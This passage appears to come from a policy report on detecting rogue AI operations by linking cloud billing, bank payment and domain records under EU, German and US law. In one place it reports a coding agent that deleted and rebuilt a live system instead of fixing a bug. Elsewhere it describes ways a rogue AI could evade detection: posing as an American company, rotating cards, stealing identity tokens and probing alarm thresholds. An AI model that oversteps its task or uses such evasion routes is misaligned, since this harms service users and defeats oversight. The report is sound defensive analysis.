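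Computable reports that the FNV, the trade union that joined the SyRI case, fears the act will lead to another scandal like the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. ICTRecht's *What does the Data Processing by Partnerships Act (WGS) mean* criticises the vague purposes of some partnerships. One partnership may process data to supervise "the proper functioning of the market", which could cover almost anyone.

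No cloud provider belongs to the taskforces. The act would let the government add one by decree if the centre couldn't reasonably achieve its purpose of protecting the financial system otherwise. An AI that laundered stolen money would fit that purpose better than one that paid its bills from honest freelance work. The decree limits how far the taskforces may follow a suspect's contacts, normally to three direct links. This reduces the risk that long chains of shared details will group strangers together, as they did with the sex advertisements. The taskforces may go further along a chain of funders, owners or business partners if they explain why, which would help against shell companies.

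### Police software in Hesse and Hamburg

The police in the German state of Hesse use hessenDATA, a platform built on software from the American company Palantir. It connects separate databases so an officer can search them all at once for links between people, places and objects. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the Hesse police used the platform thousands of times a year. Hamburg had a law nearly identical to Hesse's but hadn't used it yet.

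German constitutional law gives people a right to informational self-determination, which is the right to decide how others use their personal data. The court held that a police search across joined records can interfere with this right in two ways. It can use data for a purpose other than the one the police collected it for, and it can reveal something new about a person, which is the reason for joining the records.

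When the police change the purpose, the court asks whether they could lawfully have collected the data afresh for the new one. For the analysis itself, the requirements depend on how much it can reveal:

| Type of analysis | What the law must require |
|---|---|
| Broad data and powerful methods, such as open searches or self-learning systems | An identifiable danger to something as important as life or liberty |
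| A less serious intrusion | An identifiable danger of at least a fairly serious crime, or a lower threshold if life or liberty is at stake |
| Narrow data and simple methods that reveal only what officers could find by hand, more slowly | Respect for purpose limitation may be enough |

An "identifiable danger" means that facts already point to a particular kind of harm in the foreseeable future and to at least some of the people involved. The laws in Hesse and Hamburg didn't require one. They let the police analyse unlimited data by almost any method as a precaution against serious crime, including data about people with no known connection to a crime. The court judged all the powers the laws granted, including those the police software couldn't yet carry out.

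The court struck down Hamburg's provision immediately and let Hesse keep using its own until 30 September 2023 under stricter conditions. Hesse's police needed specific facts suggesting that someone had committed a particularly serious crime and that similar crimes would endanger lives or the state. They also had to record their reasons in writing and leave out data from sources such as phone taps.

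Hesse rewrote its law that summer. Bavaria's interior minister promised a legal basis for a similar system on the day of the ruling (Euro Security, *Herrmann*, 2023), and the state passed one in 2024. The GFF, a civil-liberties group that had coordinated the original complaints, challenged the Bavarian law in July 2025.

The German police might want to compare everyone who had run eight GPUs all month with everyone who had paid from a new bank account. If facts suggested that an AI was about to attack a hospital, the law could allow a broad analysis. If the police only wanted to see whether an AI was secretly renting servers, the law would have to limit the data and methods strictly. Matching card numbers in two short lists might be acceptable, since an officer could do it by hand. The ruling concerned data the police already held, so they would need a separate power to obtain the lists from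 the banks and cloud providers.

### What a bank may tell a cloud provider

Under the purpose limitation rule of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), companies that share records with each other may not reuse personal data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. A bank records payments to run its accounts, and a cloud provider logs usage to bill customers and keep its machines working. Neither purpose obviously includes searching for rogue AI. To decide whether a new purpose is compatible, a company considers how closely it relates to the old one, what customers would expect, how the reuse could affect them, how sensitive the data is, and what safeguards the company can apply.

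Companies have no general exemption from the GDPR for preventing crime or protecting security. EU or national legislatures can pass laws that allow personal data to be reused for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for, if this is necessary and proportionate to protect public security or prevent crime. Police forces follow a separate directive, and national security falls outside the GDPR.

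Companies can still do a good deal about a particular suspect. The GDPR's preamble recognises fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests, and it accepts that a company may report a possible crime to the authorities. Two European cloud providers cheated by someone like Charles Parks could therefore probably compare overdue accounts that shared an email domain. They would have a weaker case for comparing accounts if the customer paid on time and the only concern was that it was an AI.

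The GDPR protects people, not companies, so it generally doesn't cover a company's GPU bill. It does cover the owner's name, phone number and personal card details. An invented owner has no privacy to protect, but the bank and the compute provider may not discover that the owner is invented until they have compared their records.

EU anti-money-laundering law also bars a bank, with some exceptions, from telling outsiders that it has reported a customer or is investigating one for money laundering. The GDPR largely forbids automated decisions that seriously affect a person. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. A bank that supplied "rogue AI scores" would therefore risk breaking the GDPR if providers closed people's accounts based on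 the score alone.

### Partnerships without cloud providers

Article 75 of the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation begins to apply on 10 July 2027, AMLP Forum reports, and will give banks a clearer legal basis for sharing information. The article, *Exchange of information in the framework of partnerships for information sharing* (European Union, 2024), allows "obliged entities" such as banks to form partnerships with each other and, where applicable, with public authorities such as financial intelligence units. Members may share customers' identities, transactions, sources of funds and suspicious behaviour. Supervisors must check a partnership before it starts, and a member must make its own assessment of a partner's information before dropping a customer because of it.

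The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) lists the "obliged entities", which are businesses with anti-money-laundering duties. They include banks, cryptocurrency companies, accountants, estate agents, casinos and, from 2029, professional football clubs. Cloud providers, AI companies and domain registrars aren't on the list. A partnership could therefore combine an operation's card payments with its stablecoin purchases at an exchange, but a cloud provider couldn't join and add its usage records.

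The new regulation has already ended one large effort to combine payment records. Five Dutch banks had set up Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) to look for patterns that no single bank could see. Computer Weekly's *Dutch banking's transaction monitoring utility gets green light* reported that the banks together handled 9.8 billion payments a year. *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* (O'Donoghue, 2024) reports that the banks decided in July 2024 to wind TMNL down because its model was incompatible with the regulation. Privacy Web explains that the regulation permits joint monitoring only for high-risk customers.

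That restriction makes it harder to detect a rogue AI operation, because banks may never be allowed to share information about a customer who looks ordinary to all of them. Much will depend on how banks decide who is high-risk. AMLA (2026), the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, is preparing guidelines with the European Data Protection Board. MLex (2026) reports that the two bodies plan to consult on a draft in the first half of 2027, so the final version may not be ready when Article 75 takes effect.

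### Orders for billing and domain records

Investigators who already have a suspect can now get cloud records from other EU countries more quickly. Under the e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, a judge or prosecutor can send an order directly to a provider's office or legal representative in another member state. The provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. A provider that offers services in the EU must comply even if it stores the data elsewhere. Denmark doesn't take part in the regulation.

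| Record | Can an order reach it? | For which crimes? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud or hosting customer's name, address, billing and payment details | Yes | Any |
| Domain holder's details, including those behind a privacy service | Yes | Any |
| Detailed cloud usage logs | Probably, as "traffic data" | Mainly those with a maximum sentence of at least three years, plus certain cyber and payment offences |
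| Files stored with a cloud provider | Yes | As for usage logs |
| Requests to an AI model through an API | Unclear | As for usage logs, if covered |
| A bank's own transaction records | No | Not applicable |

The regulation may not cover API requests, because it covers data-processing services only if storing data is a defining part of the service. A rented server with a disk fits that condition better than an AI model that answers a question and keeps a log.

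The regulation excludes financial services, but it covers the payment details that a cloud provider holds. As with an American subpoena, investigators can get a card number from the provider and take it to the bank. If the bank is in another country, they usually need a European Investigation Order, which can take 30 days to approve and another 90 to carry out.

An e-Evidence order must concern a specific crime that has already happened. It must also name the user or give another identifier, such as an account name, unless its purpose is to find out who the user is. Investigators can ask who was using a particular network address during an attack, but not for a list of every customer running eight GPUs.

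NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive, should make domain records more reliable. It requires registrars to collect each domain holder's name, email address and phone number, and to have procedures for verifying them. Registrars must answer justified requests for the data within 72 hours. However, the directive's preamble calls for verifying only one means of contact, and an AI agent can easily confirm an email address. The required data doesn't include payment details. Member states had until October 2024 to put NIS2 into national law, but in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of them that they hadn't fully done so.

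### Whether privacy law favours the attacker

In May, the British defence think tank RUSI published *Algorithms of Evasion*, a study of how North Korea and Iran use AI to evade sanctions. In it, Arnold (2026) argues that privacy law puts defenders at a disadvantage. Attackers can train their models on leaked financial records, public data and criminal forums, while banks' models learn only from "fragmented slices" because laws such as the GDPR prevent banks from pooling transactions across borders. Arnold recommends a legal exemption for a shared pool of coded data.

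Arnold cites some evidence for this from Project Aurora, run by the Bank for International Settlements, in which collaborative analysis improved the detection of money laundering. The end of TMNL also shows that European rules can stop banks from combining payment records, although the banks blamed the anti-money-laundering regulation rather than the GDPR.

But Arnold overstates what privacy law forbids. The example is a bank in Singapore that can't train its model on a London bank's transactions. Neither city is in the EU, though Britain has kept its own version of the GDPR. Within the EU, the GDPR forbids using privacy as a reason to restrict the flow of personal data between member states. The articles Arnold cites limit automated decisions, require companies to use no more data than they need, and entitle people to know how companies use their data. These rules make a large pool of data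 harder to justify, but they don't ban it.

Banks may also be able to train a shared model without exchanging names. In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that coded data isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient who can't trace it back to anyone. Arnold describes another experiment, Project Hertha, in which AI models were 26% better at finding previously unseen criminal behaviour, and concludes that such models can work from network patterns instead of personal data. Coded data is less useful once an investigator has to identify a customer.

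Attackers may learn from a leaked file how a bank's customers behaved last year, but not whom the bank is watching now. Arnold also points out that attackers can discover a bank's alarm thresholds by making small test payments. They could do that no matter how much data the banks pooled.

Arnold's point that each defender has only a fragment of the data holds for a rogue AI operation, but changing the GDPR wouldn't be enough to fix the problem. Even a pool of every European bank's payments would contain no usage records, and the cloud providers that hold those records would still be outside the anti-money-laundering partnerships.

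The Hague court wanted someone to be able to check why the system had flagged a person, and the German court warned that automated analysis could turn innocent people into suspects. These concerns also matter to investigators, because an unchecked model could waste their time on false alarms as well as invade people's privacy.

European law leaves more room for targeted joins. Suppose a cloud provider notices that a customer's server is attacking a hospital. EU law requires hosting companies to tell the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. A prosecutor could then get the customer's billing details within hours, ask a registrar about the domain, and use the card number to request records from the bank. Those records might arrive in days if the bank is in the same country, or in about four months if it isn't.

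## Proposals for cloud identity checks and a body to hold the joined record

A government that wanted to join purchase records would start from what its agencies already hold. The table compares the United States with Germany.

| Record | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Bank reports of suspicious transactions | FinCEN | Financial intelligence unit, within the customs administration |
| Export declarations | Customs and the Census Bureau; BIS can search them | Customs |
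| Cloud customers | No agency | No agency |
| Domain holders | No agency; registrars and registries | No agency; registrars and DENIC, the cooperative that runs .de |
| API customers | No agency | No agency |

No agency in the United States or Germany holds all five types of record. BIS comes closest in the United States, because it can search both bank reports and export declarations. Germany's customs administration has received both since 2017, when the financial intelligence unit became part of it, but the unit works independently of the officers who clear exports.

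Both countries have the same gaps, because cloud providers, registrars and AI companies keep their own customer lists. An operation that rents its GPUs would therefore appear in these public records only if a bank reported it. Bollinger and colleagues also found no institution that combines expertise in network monitoring, financial intelligence and procurement records to look for AI systems outside human control.

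### A threshold for the largest customers

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that cloud providers run KYC checks on customers whose computing use reaches a very high threshold. The threshold would be a total number of operations, which a provider can work out from the chip-hours it bills. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models of the time, which only a handful of models would have exceeded. A provider would set warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off any customer that reached it without passing the checks.

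For each customer above the threshold, the provider would collect:

- the company's registration documents, tax number and directors
- the name, date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number of each owner
- a general description of what the computing power is for

The provider would also monitor whether usage fitted that description, without looking at the customer's code or data. It would report customers to the government, through a new unit in the Commerce Department, only if they matched a "high-risk" profile. A customer might match if it was on a US sanctions list, had strong links to a country of concern, or requested far more computing power than the leading models need.

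It might also include customers whose funding is unclear. This is the only part of the proposal that involves payments, and the provider would ask the customer about the funding, not the customer's bank.

In a footnote, Egan and Heim describe a model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks computing power to copy itself, and they recommend making sure that whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity. But their threshold is too high to serve that purpose. GPT-4's training is commonly estimated at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take eight H100s about 80 years of running continuously at full speed. Egan and Heim accept that the scheme would miss smaller models, and they leave aside the computing power used to run models after training.

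They also suggested combining their scheme with a light check on every customer. The Commerce Department already had instructions to propose one for foreigners.

### The rule that Commerce proposed

In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), that would have made American cloud providers identify all their foreign customers, however small. The rule's term for these companies is infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers.

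The rule rested on two executive orders. President Trump's order of January 2021 told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign cloud customers, because hackers were renting American servers and replacing them faster than investigators could trace them. President Biden's order of October 2023 added identity checks by foreign resellers and reports on AI training. The rule left Americans out because both orders relied partly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency.

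The text of the rule, which AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) reproduces, lists what a provider would have had to obtain from a foreign customer:

- name and address, and for a company, anyone who controls it or owns at least 25%
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number, account number or cryptocurrency wallet address
- email address and telephone number
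- the internet addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each visit

Providers would have kept these records for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it. The records contain nearly the same details an investigator needs to link cloud accounts to payment records. An investigator can use a full card number to identify the bank that issued the card, and can look up a wallet address on the public ledger.

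The rule would have improved cloud providers' customer records, but nearly all of this information would have stayed with the providers, so no agency would have had a list to search. Each provider would have sent the department a yearly certificate describing its checks and giving its number of customers, the number of foreign accounts it had failed to verify and a list of its foreign resellers. The department would have received a customer's name and payment details only if a foreigner trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

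It did allow some comparison between companies. A provider could have been exempted from the identity checks by running an approved programme against abuse. In deciding on an exemption, the department would have considered whether the provider belonged to a consortium for "privacy-preserving data sharing and analytics". As described, the consortium would have linked cloud providers with each other but not with banks.

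### Objections, costs and what came next

Most of the objections on record date from 2021, when the department asked for views and received 21 comments. Many commenters supported keeping records. Some said that capable attackers would get around any identity check, and most expected substantial costs. Others warned that the plan's additional power to restrict accounts from particular countries or people would drive foreign customers to foreign providers.

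The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because nobody knew how many resellers the rule would affect. The estimate assumes that checking each new account takes 20 minutes and costs $39. The low end assumes 20 providers with 100 new accounts each, or 2,000 checks a year nationwide, which seems far too few for a market that includes Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Checking ten million accounts, the number in the earlier invented example, would cost about $390 million. The bureau said it lacked the data to put a value on the benefits.

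Comments closed in April 2024, and no final rule appears to have followed. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the proposal as not enacted. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes Biden's 2023 order, which provided part of the proposal's legal basis, as "now-repealed". The repeal weakens the legal basis for the reports on AI training and the checks by resellers more than for the basic identity check, which comes from Trump's 2021 order.

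The government has since concentrated on where chips go and who can use them from abroad. On 15 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced an interim rule to stop companies getting around export controls by renting chips in third countries. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule restricts sales to some foreign data centres and requires licences for five more countries. The announcement doesn't mention identity checks on cloud customers.

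Congress has a closer replacement before it. The House record dates the introduction of U.S. Congress' *Cloud Security Act* (2026) to 30 June, but accounts of the bill conflict:

- IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes a bill that would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department.
- Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* describes what seems to be the same bill, but as one that would require KYC rules.
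- A draft bill in the U.S. Congress (2026), dated 11 January, would make providers verify foreign customers and pass some of the results to intelligence agencies and the government's cybersecurity agency. It may be an earlier version.

Mandatory checks would create new records to join, while a voluntary channel would only let a provider warn the government without waiting for a subpoena. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* reports that the House passed a separate bill, on the use of controlled chips through the cloud, in January 2026. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

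### What either plan would do about a small operation

| Operation | Egan and Heim's scheme | Commerce's 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Eight rented H100s, foreign customer | Too small | Identity check, but no report to the government |
| Eight rented H100s, apparently American company | Too small | Exempt |
| API agent spending $2,250 a month | Too small | Probably exempt |
| Domain registration | Not covered | Expressly excluded |
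| Large training run by a foreign customer | Identity check; report if high-risk | Identity check and report |

Neither plan would have detected a small rogue AI operation, though the Commerce rule might have obstructed one, because agents still failed identity checks in the 2025 tests described earlier. The rule probably wouldn't have required checks on API customers. It covers services on which customers can run software they choose, and someone who sends requests to a company's model normally can't do that.

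The easiest way around the rule would have been to appear American. The rule treats any company organised under US law as American and exempts its account if all the owners are American too. A provider would have had to check such a claim with "reasonable due diligence", but Arnold warns that generative AI can mass-produce convincing driving licences and bank statements. Charles Parks and Hao Global were American, so they wouldn't have needed forgeries.

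The rule would have been more useful after investigators had found an operation by other means. If they had traced a hospital attack to a server whose renter had left a year earlier, the provider would still have had the renter's card number and login times.

### An enclave for bank data

Arnold's RUSI study of sanctions evasion proposes an identity check for cloud customers and a protected place for pooled data. Governments would require cloud providers to verify the identity of anyone who rents enough high-performance capacity to run networks of AI agents. The study gives no threshold, and a sensible one would be hard to set because agents that call a model through an API can run on a laptop. A threshold low enough to include their servers would include nearly every cloud customer.

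Arnold calls the protected, shared pool of coded data mentioned earlier a "National Security Data Enclave". It would be an isolated computer environment for bank transactions from several countries, used only to train models that detect the financing of weapons programmes. Arnold would give the banks immunity from the usual liabilities under consumer privacy law.

Arnold's two proposals would therefore not join cloud identities with bank data. The cloud providers would keep the identities, and the enclave would hold only bank data. The enclave's purpose would also rule out looking up a particular customer. Banks could run the finished model on their own accounts, which might improve the payment flag in the earlier example but wouldn't add a second record stream.

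Two smaller proposals in the study would target AI agents directly. One is a "know-your-API" standard, which would require an AI agent using a bank's programming interface to carry an identity token tied to a verified person. If cloud providers required the same token, it would be an excellent field for linking their records to the banks' records. A rogue agent would then have to steal a token or buy only from sellers that didn't require one. The other proposal is an automatic freeze on software-initiated payments that move implausibly fast, such as through ten countries in ten seconds, but an operation that pays one cloud bill a month would not trigger it.

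### An international monitor

Bollinger and colleagues propose an organisation instead of a data store. It would be an international federation of bodies rather than one central office, independent of any single country and of the AI companies. They think philanthropists could fund it now.

The monitor would begin with public material. One model is the Loss of Control Observatory, which has documented hundreds of incidents from conversations with AI systems that users posted online. Analysts would also search domain lookups, certificate logs and hosting data for signs that an AI system had made unexpected connections or copied itself. The monitor would seek non-public records through government AI safety institutes and data-sharing agreements with infrastructure companies.

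The spam researchers also started from public material, but the monitor would next need regulatory access. Bollinger and colleagues rate the chance of spotting an AI that copies itself across servers as low with open sources and high with regulatory access, and they acknowledge that the mechanisms for that access don't yet exist. A charity can't subpoena a cloud provider, and an organisation outside every national jurisdiction would also need each country's law to let it receive records.

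Purchases are also a secondary concern for the monitor. Bollinger and colleagues treat billing anomalies as a complement to other evidence, and for now they would put more effort into AI systems that exceed their instructions inside an institution. Their example is a coding agent at Amazon's cloud division that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025 and instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage that no bank or registrar would have recorded.

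### Three ways to compare the records

Suppose that a government did want a join. It could copy everyone's records into a central database, send queries to the companies that hold them, or have the companies match encrypted identifiers. Egan and Heim mention one method of encrypted matching, called private set intersection, as a way for cloud providers to find customers who split their work between companies. A common version would work like this for a cloud provider and a bank:

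1. Both convert each card number *x* into a large number *h(x)*, using the same public formula.
2. The provider raises its numbers to a secret power *a*, and the bank raises its own to a secret power *b*. They exchange the results.
3. Each raises the other's numbers to its own secret power. Because (*h(x)*^*a*)^*b* equals (*h(x)*^*b*)^*a*, a card on both lists ends up as the same value.
4. They compare the final values and learn which customers they share.

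The arithmetic uses a number system in which nobody can practically work backwards to the secret powers. Without those powers, the method would be unsafe. In a 16-digit card number, the first six or more digits identify the issuer and another is a check digit, which leaves about a billion possibilities for any one issuer. A computer could run them all through the public formula in seconds and recognise every card on the list.

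In the earlier example of ten million accounts, a query could look for customers with both a cloud flag and a payment flag. The cloud provider has flagged 100,006 accounts, six of them rogue. Among these, banks have also flagged 20,000 of the legitimate accounts, mostly start-ups, and three of the rogue ones. As before, the bank's record and the cloud account are assumed to show the same card only half the time.

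| Design | What it reveals | What it costs | Rogue operations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central database | Records on all ten million customers, to the agency | A secure store and constant copying | Up to 3 |
| Queries to each holder | 100,006 names, to the agency and the banks | Staff time at every bank, and days or weeks per query | Up to 3 |
| Encrypted card numbers | About 10,000 matches and the length of each list, to the companies | Agreements and common formats; very little computing | 1.5 on average |

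With a central database, the agency would hold the records of nearly ten million people and companies to find about 20,000 with both flags. It could match on names, addresses and telephone numbers as well as cards, so it would have the best chance of linking all three rogue operations.

Queries would expose fewer people, but 80,003 of the names would belong to customers with no payment flag. Their banks would learn that a cloud provider found them suspicious, and might treat them differently. The agency could limit this by sending each bank only the cards it had issued, but it would then miss customers who paid with another bank's card. To catch them, it would have to send every name to every bank.

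Encrypted matching would hide the customers who don't match. At about 20,000 encryptions a second, a modern processor core would need around ten seconds for lists of this size. But the method finds only exact matches, so it would miss "Acme Ltd" and "Acme Limited", which encrypt to different values. It would also miss an operation that uses a new card for each account, because the lists would have no card number in common. The companies could repeat the match with email addresses and telephone numbers, but this would produce more coincidental matches.

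Even with encryption, around 10,000 legitimate start-ups would still be identified as suspects, and somebody would have to review them. All three designs would also miss the seven rogue operations that do not have both flags.

The strongest argument for a central database is that nobody knows what to look for. A database would let analysts try one pattern after another on the same records, including old ones. With queries or encrypted matching, they would have to choose the flags and identifiers in advance. A smaller step might provide much of that benefit. If Arnold's enclave held cloud usage records as well as payment records, linked by matching codes, it could supply the joined sample of honest customers suggested earlier, without names.

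Investigators who already have one suspect need none of these designs, because the card number on the cloud account identifies the right bank.

### The case against building any of them

A joined record would be worth stealing. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. In 2020 journalists published articles based on more than 2,100 leaked bank reports to FinCEN. A rogue AI operation with hacking skills would also have a reason to break in, because the record would show which of its accounts had been flagged. Encrypted matching avoids a central store, but the cloud providers would have to keep full card numbers, which many sellers now leave to a payment company to avoid the risk of theft.

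Governments may also use the records for other purposes. The dispute over using tax addresses for immigration enforcement shows how data sharing designed for particular suspects can expand to tens of thousands of names. Limiting the enclave to training models is a good safeguard in principle, but the immunity that Arnold proposes would remove one way for customers to enforce that limit.

Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in 2022 on complying with rules against financial crime, and a 2024 budget of $229 million for FinCEN. From 1972 to 1985, regulators didn't enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Reports then rose sharply, and so did customers' attempts to avoid being reported. This spending addresses crimes with known victims, whereas nobody has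 confirmed a rogue AI operation.

Bollinger and colleagues answer that waiting is dangerous, because AI systems are moving from the cloud to local machines and the chance to build detection systems may be disappearing. The same trend weakens the case for an expensive database, which would cover less each year. Identity checks on cloud customers are easier to defend than a body that exists only to find rogue AI in joined records. The checks would also help against hackers and chip smugglers, so detecting rogue AI needn't justify their whole cost.

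A trial would cost much less than any of these designs. Bollinger and colleagues recommend exercises in which researchers release agents in a controlled environment and see which traces reveal them. With the consent of a bank, a cloud provider and a registrar, researchers could also give the agents a budget to rent servers and register domains. Analysts could then try to find the agents among the companies' ordinary customers, first with one company's records and then with records from all three.
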